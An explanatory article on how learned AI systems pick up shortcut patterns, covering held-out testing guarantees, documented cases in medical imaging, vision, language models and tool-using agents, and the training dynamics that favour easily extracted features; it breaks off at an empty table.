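# How learned AI systems pick up wrong patterns, and when relying on them is justified

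## What is a learned pattern, and when is it the wrong one?

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from fitting adjustable numbers, called weights, to data. Spam filters, chatbots and programs that look for disease in medical images are examples. The designers supply examples and a measure of success rather than writing out rules, and a training procedure searches for weights that score well. Much of the appeal is that this works even when nobody can state the rule in advance, as with recognising a face. But many different rules can fit the same examples, and training may find one that relies on a property of the data the designers never had in mind. A system that relies on such a property can pass its tests and then fail when conditions change.

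### How a system learns from examples

*Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, uses a spam filter to introduce the subject to philosophers. Each training example consists of an input, which is the text of an email with its metadata, and a label, "spam" or "not spam". The designers assume that their examples are random draws from some larger population of emails, called the training distribution. They want a function that labels new emails correctly, and its accuracy is the probability that it correctly labels a new random draw from that distribution.

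In most current systems the function is a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes such a network as layers of simple processing units ("neurons") joined by connections, whose strengths are called weights. In a network for images, the early layers may come to respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Training usually starts from random weights. The network produces outputs for a batch of examples, and a formula called the loss turns its errors into a single number, which is higher when the errors are worse. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. After thousands or millions of repetitions, the outputs mostly match the labels. Any property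 of the input that helps the outputs match the labels will lower the loss, whether or not that property is the reason the labels are right.

Language models go through the same loop, with text as the source of the labels. In pre-training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that follows. This stage gives the model broad knowledge, but it does not ensure that the model follows a user's instructions, as the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes. Developers therefore continue training on pairs of instructions and good responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the next steps, which use human feedback. People compare several responses to the same request, and a separate reward model learns to predict which response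 they prefer. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system towards whatever earns it a higher score, then shifts the language model towards responses that the reward model rates highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer can supply the reward instead. Each stage uses different data and a different measure of success, so each can teach its own unintended pattern.

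### What a held-out test guarantees

A good score on the training examples is weak evidence that a system has learned a general pattern, since a system with enough weights could have stored the answers. Designers therefore use one part of their data, the training set, to fit the weights and keep the rest for a held-out test.

The mathematics behind this practice is short. Suppose that the designers have settled on a system, and that they test it on n cases drawn independently from the training distribution. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the guarantee from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963:

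P(|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2exp(−2nε²)

The left side is the probability that the test score misses the true accuracy by ε or more. Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives a margin of √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 10,000 test cases, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, so a system that gets 90% of them right has a true accuracy between 88.6% and 91.4%, at 95% confidence. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes 40,000 cases. The bound holds for any system, regardless of how many weights it has, and applying it doesn't require understanding how the system works.

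It does require that the designers choose their system without looking at the test cases. If they try many systems on one test set and keep the best scorer, the winning score will tend to be too high, sometimes by a lot, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains. Strictly, then, a test set should be used only once. Grote and colleagues add that every example the designers keep for testing is one they cannot use to find a better system. In practice, though, model builders download popular test sets from the internet and reuse them freely, according to *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The essay reports that the ranking of image models has carried over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, while their accuracy figures have not, even where the datasets are similar. Language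 models also learn from huge collections of web text, and an outside tester often cannot know whether that text included the test questions.

For wrong patterns, the most important condition is that the test cases and the cases in actual use come from the same distribution. Measured accuracy describes the population that supplied the test cases. If one hospital tests a program on its own scans and a second hospital then buys it, the bound holds only for the first hospital. Testing on a million cases from the first hospital would narrow the margin to about 0.14 points, but the measured accuracy would still describe the wrong patients. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how general-purpose systems perform in the real world. It attributes the gap partly to outdated or overly narrow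 tests, and partly to systems that have trained on the test questions.

### Four kinds of decision rule

Every trained system implements some decision rule from inputs to outputs. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules by the tests they pass and illustrates the scheme with a network that learned to tell stars from moons.

The training set contained 4,000 images of 200 by 200 pixels, half showing a star and half a moon. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. A plain network of three fully connected layers reached 100% accuracy in training and also did well on new images with the same layout. On 2,000 test images in which either shape could appear anywhere, its accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance. The network had learned where the shapes appeared but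 almost nothing about what they looked like.

The table works through five rules that a system might use on this task.

| Rule | Training images | Held-out test | Positions randomised | Sizes randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Recall the label of each stored image | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Go by location | passes | passes | fails | passes |
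| Count the white pixels (moons are smaller) | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Go by shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Only some of all possible rules fit the training data. Only some of those also pass a held-out test, and only some of the rules that pass will keep working when conditions change in ways the designers care about. Geirhos and colleagues call this last group the intended solution. Statisticians call such a change in conditions a distribution shift, and a shortcut is a rule that passes the held-out test but fails under the shift. Location and pixel count are both shortcuts here. They pass a held-out test with the original layout, as shape does, so that test can't be used to distinguish them from shape.

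The second row of the table is a case of overfitting, because the rule fits the training examples but fails on new cases from the same distribution. Grote and colleagues explain the cause by comparing two ways of drawing a curve through data points. Moving one point hardly changes a straight line, but it can greatly change a polynomial of degree five, which has enough freedom to fit individual points. A close fit to the sample may then be badly misleading about future cases. Neural networks have far more freedom than such a polynomial. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that standard networks easily fitted a dataset whose true labels had been replaced with random ones. Their accuracy on test images was no better than chance, because the random labels left nothing to learn. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) adds that networks that have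 memorised the same random labels agree on the training examples but still differ substantially on inputs they have not seen. A held-out test exposes this kind of failure, but it does not reveal when a network relies on a shortcut.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image and so can make little use of location. It scored 100% on both the training images and the randomised ones. The network may have learned shape, but it could also have achieved this score by counting white pixels. Only a test with varied sizes could distinguish between these explanations. A system that passes a test for one shortcut may be using another, which is partly why good test scores do not establish what a system has learned.

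### Why "wrong" depends on a purpose

In the stars-and-moons data, location predicted the label in all 4,000 training images. The network therefore learned a real regularity, which would have suited someone who wanted to sort images by the object's location. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder", although people often have firm expectations.

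A shortcut differs from a chance pattern because it persists in new samples from the same source. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of a chance link between the phase of the moon and air quality that appears in one small sample and disappears in the next. They also describe a harder case. The range of the tides is correlated with the brightness of the night because the moon's phase drives both. Neither causes the other, so the correlation is spurious by the usual statistical definition. But it is also stable, and a model that predicted tides from brightness might do reasonably well. Causation therefore seems the wrong criterion for judging a learned system. It is more useful to call a link spurious if it holds in the training data but not in all the conditions in which people will use the system.

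Machine learning researchers mostly reason in this practical way. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on the subject and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. The most common complaint, in 126 papers, was that a correlation does not generalise to new data. In 104 papers the objection was that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it is harmful, and in 53 that a human would not use it. A paper could count more than once. These standards can conflict. A program that finds a sign of disease doctors cannot see is using a correlation a human would not use, and it may be more valuable for that reason. No rule generalises to every conceivable change of conditions, so the purpose has to determine which changes matter. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely specify which ones they mean.

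Formal definitions do not remove the need for this judgement. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core feature and a spurious feature. During training, the spurious feature carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks, but it carries no such information once the system is in use. The paper defines shortcut learning as relying on the spurious feature. This precise definition fits many practical cases, but taken literally it excludes the stars and moons example. There, shape alone determines the answer, so location adds no information, yet the network relied on location. A shortcut can therefore replace the intended feature as well as supplement it. In either case, somebody has to decide which feature is the core one, based on the task.

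Animals do something similar. Geirhos and colleagues recount how rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was puzzling because the rat retina supports crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for odour, they could no longer tell the colours apart. The story is an anecdote from a personal communication with the experimental psychologist Nicholas Rawlins, not a published experiment, but the phenomenon is well known in comparative psychology, where it is called unintended cue learning. The rats did solve the maze, but the experimenters drew the wrong conclusion about their eyesight. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to a student who learns a textbook by rote and does well on a multiple-choice exam. AI agents, meaning systems that take actions with tools, can pick up cues in much the same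 way. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), an agent learned to associate a marker in the question with web search, and then searched when the marker appeared on a mathematics problem that called for running code.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude from the animal work that a score on a dataset is not the same as the ability behind it. They adapt a rule of caution from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan and propose not crediting a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain its performance. This seems right as a default for interpreting test results, but showing that a particular system lacks the ability takes further testing.

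### Accuracy, reliability and justified reliance

Accuracy is an average over cases, and it leaves out much that a user needs to know. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow a broader notion of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They ask whether a system gives the same result on repeated runs, copes with small changes in its conditions, and has confidence that matches how often it succeeds. They also ask how much damage its failures do. Grote and colleagues start from a narrower sense, in which reliability is just accuracy on the training distribution.

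Two agents can have the same accuracy but differ widely in consistency. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of results on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average this over tasks. One agent might always succeed on 80% of its tasks and always fail on the rest, while another has an 80% chance of success on every task. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.36. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second may fail on any task. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

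More recent models show a gap too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When the researchers counted a group as passed only if a model answered all four variants correctly on four runs each, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. If the errors fell at random on 3% of attempts, a model would get all sixteen answers right only about 61% of the time, so the errors cluster on particular questions. These results are not failure rates for everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly.

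To rely on a system is to act on its output, or believe it, without independently confirming that it is right. Whether this is justified depends on the system, the person's evidence, and how much harm an error would do. If a doctor uses a program that has only been tested at another hospital, it may be just as accurate on the new patients, but the doctor has little reason to think so and would be relying on luck. Relying on a much less accurate program can be justified where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. Philosophers disagree about what justification requires, and in particular about whether a good record is enough when people can't see how the system works.

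Grote and colleagues also stress that a prediction is not yet a decision. A clinician or judge usually has other evidence and an existing view of the case, and must decide how much weight to give the program's output. An accurate program could still make decisions worse, for instance if a clinician defers to it in just the cases where it tends to be wrong. Held-out tests do not measure this effect on decisions. They say the ideal evidence would be a randomised trial comparing clinicians' decisions with and without the program, although they note that such trials are harder to run well for software than for drugs.

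## Which wrong patterns have been found in practice?

Researchers have documented shortcuts in medical imaging, photography, materials science, language models and AI agents. In some cases, a system picked up a correlation that nobody knew was in the data. In others, researchers planted the correlation to see whether a system would use it. A planted correlation can show that a system takes a shortcut when one is available, but not how often ordinary data contains one.

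### Cases from before 2025

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces spurious correlations to two origins. Some exist in the world. For example, waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, so a program meant to tell them apart can score well by using the background. Others come from how people collect data. If only the waterbird pictures in a dataset carried a photographer's signature, the signature would predict the label in that dataset but not elsewhere.

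The best-known medical case arose from how the data were collected. In 2018 a team led by John Zech trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays pooled from different hospitals. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, against about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, so the hospital alone was a strong predictor of pneumonia. The networks could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.86. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In three of five comparisons, the networks did worse on X-rays from a hospital that had supplied no training data.

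Dermatologists often mark suspicious moles with surgical ink. In 2019 a team led by Julia Winkler showed a melanoma classifier the same lesions with and without ink. It correctly classified 84% of the harmless moles when they were unmarked but only 46% when they were marked. Because the lesions were the same, the ink must have caused the difference.

The wolf classifier that relied on snow was made faulty on purpose, which people often don't realize. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They wanted to test whether an explanation of the classifier's decisions would help people notice the fault.

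In 2024, Peter Schilling's group at Dartmouth trained networks on a task that should be impossible, predicting from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The AUROC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. This score is the probability that a network ranks a random patient who avoids the item above a random patient who doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. Knees presumably don't show whether someone avoids beans, and the group linked the predictions to other things the images revealed, such as where the X-ray was taken, which correlated with diet. A better-than-chance score on a medical image is therefore weak evidence that the image contains a sign of the condition.

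### A diagnostic model that recognised the machine

The hospitals in the pneumonia case used different equipment and treated very different patients. More recently, *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether much smaller differences could also lead networks to learn a wrong pattern. The networks diagnose peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs, from photoacoustic images. To make these images, a machine sends pulses of laser light into tissue and records the sound that the tissue gives off as it absorbs them. The images can show how much oxygen the blood carries.

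Bender and colleagues examined four machines of the same commercial model. In water-bath tests, the machines differed in sensor noise and laser energy. Scans of people also revealed that one machine had four broken sensors and a ring-shaped noise pattern, and that every eighth sensor on another responded slightly too early. The researchers then corrected the images in five steps, which included filling in for the broken sensors and aligning the depth of the skin. The statistical dependence between the images and the machine, where 0 means none, fell from 0.440 to 0.189, while the dependence between the images and the disease stayed at about 0.04. Even after correction, the images carried more information about the machine than about the disease.

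A network could still use that information to identify the machine. On corrected scans of 295 people from two of the machines, its AUROC was 1.0. Given only a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, it reached 0.98 with all the wavelengths and 0.74 with only one. Cropping out the visibly faulty regions would therefore not have hidden the machine's identity.

The main experiment varied the correlation between machine and disease in the training data, measured by the phi coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. If half the people are ill and each machine has scanned half the people, phi is the difference between the two machines' shares of ill people. A phi of 0.5 then means that 75% of the people scanned on one machine are ill, compared with 25% on the other.

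Networks trained at that strength diagnosed well only when the test data had the same link or a stronger one. Their scores fell steadily as the link in the test data weakened and then reversed. These networks tended to call people ill if the scan came from the first machine and healthy if it came from the second. Networks trained on data with no link performed about equally well on every test set. At a strength of 1, the diagnosis depended entirely on the machine. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the networks were consistent with this. Networks trained with no link relied mainly on the central tissue, while those trained with stronger links relied increasingly on noisy areas, including pixels above the skin.

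The bias was already present when the link between machine and disease had a strength (phi) of 0.25, which corresponds to 62.5% ill on one machine and 37.5% on the other. Two clinics with different kinds of patients could easily differ by that much. Chance can also produce such a difference: in a sample of 60 people with no true link between machine and disease, a phi of 0.25 or more in either direction turns up about one time in twenty. Having equal numbers of ill and healthy people overall doesn't prevent the bias if most of the ill people were measured on the same machine. Even a study with a single machine can have this problem if it scans the patients first and the healthy volunteers months later, since sensors wear out in the meantime.

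This result may not generalise. The two machines were different versions of the model, so part of the effect may come from the version and not from the individual machine. Diagnosis was also much harder than recognising the machine, with an AUROC of about 0.77 against 1.0, and the shortcut might matter less for a disease that is easier to diagnose. Bender and colleagues set the strength of the link themselves, so they did not find this shortcut in a clinical product. But they did show that using identical equipment, a common precaution, isn't enough.

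Equipment is only one possible shortcut. Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025) had reported in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* that models can use the patient's sex as a shortcut in photoacoustic imaging. In the later dataset, about 65% of the patients were men, compared with 46% of the healthy volunteers, so a model could also have used sex as a cue there, although the images carried less information about sex than about the machine.

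### Noise in place of a physical signal

In the photoacoustic study, scores fell once the link changed, which exposed the shortcut. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* describes two networks that reached similar scores in different ways. Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published the work in *Communications Materials* in October 2026.

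The networks had to estimate the proportions of two crystal forms, alpha and beta, in a titanium alloy from its X-ray diffraction pattern. A crystal's regular layers of atoms scatter X-rays strongly at particular angles, producing peaks (the Bragg reflections) whose positions and strengths reveal the crystal structure. A materials scientist would read the proportions from these peaks.

Both networks first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. One then trained on simulated diffraction patterns as well, before both trained on the same 250 patterns from real experiments. Both were highly accurate in conventional tests. The researchers then tested how robust the predictions were and mapped which parts of the input had influenced them. The network that had trained on simulated patterns relied on the Bragg reflections, while the other relied on background texture and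 pixel noise.

Radar Digital does not explain how noise could predict an alloy's composition. Samples of similar composition may have gone through the instrument under similar conditions, so that the background varied with the alloy. If so, the first network would fail on patterns from another laboratory, much as the pneumonia networks did. This remains a guess, because maps of influence show where a network gets its information but not how it uses it. The comparison indicates fairly clearly that the simulated patterns made the difference, since they were the only addition. A simulation can vary the crystal structure without reproducing the incidental features of a particular instrument.

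### Texture and shape

Image networks can rely on texture to recognise objects where people rely on shape. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and several co-workers tested both on pictures in which shape and texture pointed to different answers, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while a standard network called ResNet-50 did so only 22% of the time. Texture had been a good guide in the photographs the network learned from.

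In *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, Voss (2026) reports on a much broader comparison, which Biyu He's team at New York University published in *iScience* in September 2026. The team altered pictures of common objects such as cats, cars and corn on the cob so that overall shape, internal parts and texture varied separately, then showed the altered pictures to people and to more than 200 networks. The networks did worse than the people when only the overall shape was informative. A quirk of one design is unlikely to explain a result shared by so many networks.

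Voss also calls the problem structural, rather than a matter of data or scale, but the evidence for that is much weaker. By the same account, the leading hypothesis is that training on huge sets of photographs reinforces reliance on texture, and the proposed remedies include different training data. Older results also suggest that data matters. Geirhos and his co-workers kept the design of ResNet-50 the same but trained it on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless. When shape and texture conflicted, the retrained network went by shape 81% of the time. Scale seems to help too. In 2023 Google researchers reported that a network with 22 billion weights went by shape in 87% of such conflicts, close to the human figure, compared with 20% to 30% for most earlier networks.

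These results are compatible with the New York study because the two tests measure different things. Pictures with conflicting cues show which cue a network prefers, while pictures with only shape show how well it can manage without other cues. A network might prefer shape and still be worse than people at recognising a silhouette. It seems that larger networks and different data have greatly reduced the preference for texture, but that networks still use shape less well than people do.

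### Sentence structure in place of subject matter

Language models encounter correlations between a question's grammar and its subject, because people tend to ask about a given subject in a limited number of ways. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model might treat the grammar as a sign of the subject. They describe grammar by syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb.

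For the first experiment, the researchers built the correlation into the data by giving each kind of fact its own template. The facts, such as the country a place belongs to or the genre of a work, were derived from Wikipedia. The wording was deliberately neutral. For example, a sentence about a country might state only that the place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the country. The researchers then continued training OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 such examples.

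In the test, Shaib and colleagues changed the words of the prompt in several ways and also swapped in templates that had belonged to a different subject. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, which has 13 billion weights. The sentences in the second column illustrate each kind of change and are not the actual test prompts.

| Change to the prompt | Illustration | Subject's own template | Another subject's template |
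|---|---|---|---|
| None | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Accuracy fell by more than half when the prompt used another subject's template, even though the names in it were the same. Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference under the usual template, so the meanings of those words had little effect on the model's answers. Grammar alone was rarely enough to produce the expected answer in this experiment (fourth row), although Shaib and colleagues give "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" as an example of a nonsense prompt to which a model still answered "France".

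The neutral wording makes the result harder to interpret. It isolates the effect of grammar by keeping the words from giving away the subject, but it also leaves the template and the name as almost the only signs of which fact a training sentence is about. A person who saw "Paris" in a sentence pattern that had always gone with genres might not know that the expected answer was a country either. The models certainly learned the template as a cue, but the design gave them few better cues to learn.

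A second experiment avoids this problem by planting nothing and testing existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instruction data. One task was to label tweets as positive or negative. When the prompt used synonyms, the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model scored 0.85 with the task's own templates and 0.48 with templates from elsewhere. The drop was smaller, from 0.61 to 0.46, on a task that asked whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, showed a similar pattern on the tweets.

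On the sentence task, the score of Meta's Llama-4-Maverick barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.81. On the tweets, it scored 0.33 with synonyms in both conditions but 0.83 on nonsense prompts in the task's own templates, which is hard to explain by any simple account of what it had learned. In the first experiment, accuracy on paraphrases with the subject's own facts rose from 0.53 in the smallest OLMo-2 model to 0.84 in the largest. Size didn't help with templates from another subject, where the largest model lost slightly more accuracy than the smallest.

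### A cue that triggers a needless search

An agent can take a shortcut on the way to an answer and still answer correctly. *Spurious Tool Use*, the experiment in which a cue in the question triggered a web search, measured this. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for running code. In each training run, they added one cue to all the factual questions and to none of the mathematics problems. At test time, they gave the agent each mathematics problem twice, once with the cue and once without.

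The strongest effect came from a tag that looked like a label from a web index. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the agent searched the web 0.9% of the time without the tag and 40.1% with it. For an agent trained on the same questions without any tags, the rate rose only from 0.1% to 1.5%, so the habit came from training and not from the tag's ordinary meaning. Accuracy hardly changed, at 84.4% without the tag and 83.0% with it, so an evaluator who checked only the answers would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Another cue, an instruction to put the answer between special tags, raised the search rate by only 9.5 percentage points but came with a fall in accuracy from 93.4% to 81.6%.

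In the reverse experiment, the researchers attached code-related cues to the mathematics problems, but the cues did little to make the agent run code on factual questions. *Spurious Tool Use* attributes this to how well the agent had learned each task. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to about 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics. An agent may not learn to associate a cue with a tool if it has not learned to get better results by using that tool.

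The researchers also swapped the cues to check whether their meaning was responsible. Search-related cues on the mathematics problems still produced no shortcut, and code-related cues on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. So learning the task seems necessary for the shortcut, and a cue whose meaning suits the tool makes it much stronger. This conclusion rests on one tool the agent learned to use well and one it did not, so a replication with several tools would make it more convincing. If it holds up, agents could become more prone to this kind of shortcut as they improve.

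### Why the cases give no failure rate

In nearly all of these cases, the wrong pattern was a real regularity in the training data, and the usual measure of success did not reveal it. These cases were published because the systems failed, so they are not evidence that most learned systems work this way. Researchers would probably not publish a paper about a skin classifier that ignored ink. To estimate how common the problem is, they would have to test a random sample of the systems in use, including those that nobody suspects.

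It isn't clear whether the collection overstates or understates how common shortcuts are. Publishing mainly the failures makes shortcuts look more common than they are. But people usually find a shortcut only if they look for it or if conditions change. The diffraction network would have passed as a success if its makers had checked only its accuracy, and an unknown number of similar systems may be in use without having been checked for shortcuts.

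The planted correlations in Ribeiro's wolves, the strongest links between machine and disease, the one-template subjects and the tagged questions were all more extreme than those in most real data. These experiments are good evidence about cause, because the researchers changed one thing and the model's behaviour changed as a result. They don't show how often correlations that strong arise by accident, which can only be learned by studying datasets. The photoacoustic study comes closest to connecting its results to real data, because it measured the bias at several correlation strengths. A hospital could calculate the correlation (phi) in its own data and compare.

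The study of 200 networks avoids part of the selection problem because it covered a wide range of models, rather than models chosen because they had failed. It supports a general claim about one visual ability in those networks. It does not show how often they get everyday pictures wrong for this reason, because such pictures usually contain texture and detail as well as shape.

Lists of known failures also go out of date. The 2018 result on texture is a poor guide to the network that Google reported on five years later. The OLMo-2, GPT-4o and Llama models in the experiments on grammar date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may behave differently. But a system that no longer uses an old shortcut can still have others. The agent that searched the web on arithmetic problems picked up that habit while it was getting better at its task.

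## Why does training settle on a shortcut?

Training data usually contain several features that predict the label, and a network can lower its loss by using any of them. Gradient descent strengthens a feature faster if it is easy to extract from the input, even when a harder feature predicts the label better. Once the easy feature gets most examples right, the loss is low and there is little pressure to learn anything else. Whether the network later switches to the intended feature depends largely on counterexamples, the training examples in which the shortcut predicts the wrong label.

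### An example with two features

A model with two weights is enough to show this. The label y is +1 or −1. The intended feature x₁ always equals y. The shortcut x₂ equals 5y in 90% of the examples and −5y in the rest. The model computes f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts the sign of f. The product yf, called the margin, is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss on an example is log(1 + exp(−yf)).

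With a learning rate (step size) of 1, a gradient step adds to each weight the average of yx / (1 + exp(yf)) over the examples, where x is the feature which that weight multiplies. If both weights start at zero, the denominator is 2 for every example. The average of yx₁ is 1 and the average of yx₂ is 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4, so the first step gives w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2.0. The shortcut's values are also five times as large, so it contributes 10 to the size of the output, twenty times the intended feature's 0.5. The scale of 5 counts twice, once in the step and once in the output, while being wrong in 10% of the examples reduces the shortcut's influence by only a fifth.

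The model now classifies the typical examples correctly with a margin of 10.5 and misclassifies the counterexamples with a margin of −9.5. At a margin of 10.5, the factor 1 / (1 + exp(yf)) is about 0.00003, so the typical examples hardly affect the next step. The counterexamples have a factor close to 1, and they reduce the shortcut's weight. After about a dozen steps, the model gets every example right. The shortcut's relative influence declines much more slowly, because its contribution to the output settles near 1.1 while w₁ grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. It takes roughly 100,000 steps for the intended feature to have ten times the shortcut's influence.

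If the data contain no counterexamples, the model never switches, because every step moves the weights in the direction (1, 5) and leaves their ratio unchanged. The smallest weights that give every example a margin of 1 are (1, 5)/26. With these weights, any later counterexample has a margin of (1 − 25)/26, or about −0.92, so the model misclassifies it despite a perfect training score.

Real inputs also contain many incidental details, which can prevent the recovery even when counterexamples are present. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), Puli, Zhang and colleagues trained nearly the same model with 298 added inputs of pure noise and the shortcut scaled by 10. About 100 of the 1,000 training examples were counterexamples. The model reached 100% accuracy in training, but it had kept the shortcut and used the noise to memorise the counterexamples.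 On new data it was right on about 90% of the cases that fitted the shortcut and only about 30% of the others.

Training settles on the shortcut because, when there are many noise inputs, the model needs only small weights to memorise the counterexamples. Suppose the model builds its noise weights by adding up the noise patterns of the counterexamples, each multiplied by its label. The margin of each counterexample then grows in proportion to the number of noise inputs, while the disturbance to the other examples grows only with the square root of that number. Gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the smallest weights that fit all the examples with a given margin. Puli and colleagues prove that, when counterexamples are few and the shortcut's scale is large, those weights rely more on the shortcut than on the intended feature. The proof covers models with fewer weights than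 training examples, so the problem isn't confined to very large networks.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines two separate properties of a feature, predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label y. For a feature z whose sign points to one class or the other, it is the probability that y = sign(z). Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input, and it covers whatever makes a model use the feature more than its predictivity would justify. In the example above, the two features have predictivities of 100% and 90%, and the factor of 5 makes the shortcut more available.

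Hermann and colleagues varied the two properties independently by generating their own data. The intended feature had a predictivity of 90%, and the shortcut had the same predictivity or less. They spread each feature over an input of 100 numbers and multiplied the shortcut's part by a chosen factor. Because the features were correlated, even a statistically optimal classifier would make some use of the shortcut. They therefore measured "shortcut bias", which is how much more closely a network's answers follow the shortcut than the optimal classifier's do.

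When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied on this shortcut even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a larger bias towards it. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, showed the same bias on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. It favoured the larger object even when that object's colour was less predictive. This may help explain why networks so often use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a picture than the object does.

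Linear networks, whose units only add up their inputs, showed little bias towards the more available feature, while networks with nonlinear units showed a clear one. Hermann and colleagues explain this with the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation to the training of very wide networks. Under their assumptions, a linear network's prediction has a single component, so rescaling a feature changes the prediction's size but not its shape. The prediction of a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, has two components, so rescaling a feature changes their mixture and therefore the network's sensitivity to each feature. If the features are equally predictive, the mixture always favours the more available one. Otherwise, it still does so when that feature's scale multiplied by its separation between the classes is larger than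 the other feature's. The derivation covers two-layer networks and approximates the ReLU kernel by a simpler function, so it predicts the direction of the bias better than its size.

The linear model in the worked example also favoured the scaled feature. This is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' results, because the classes in their data overlap. A linear model therefore has one best setting of its weights, and rescaling a feature only rescales its weight. Scale then affects how quickly training reaches that setting. When many settings fit perfectly, as in the data without counterexamples, scale also affects which of them training reaches.

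### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find a simple rule when a more complex one would fit the data at least as well. It often helps because it steers networks away from memorising, but it does harm when the simple rule is a shortcut.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), by Harshay Shah and colleagues, reports an extreme case. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car and the other a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks still classified perfectly when the photographs were randomised, but did no better than chance when the digits were. Larger networks and several standard remedies made no difference. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same task and reports that the strongest components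 of the trained weights respond to the photographs. The networks may therefore learn something about the photograph, the harder feature, without using it to classify.

A spurious feature does little harm if it is harder to learn than the intended one. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, using two-part images in which both halves always matched the label. They measured difficulty by prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before its answer stops changing. After training, they blanked out the half they had designated as spurious.

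| Intended half (depth) | Spurious half (depth) | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy with spurious half blank |
|---|---|---|---|
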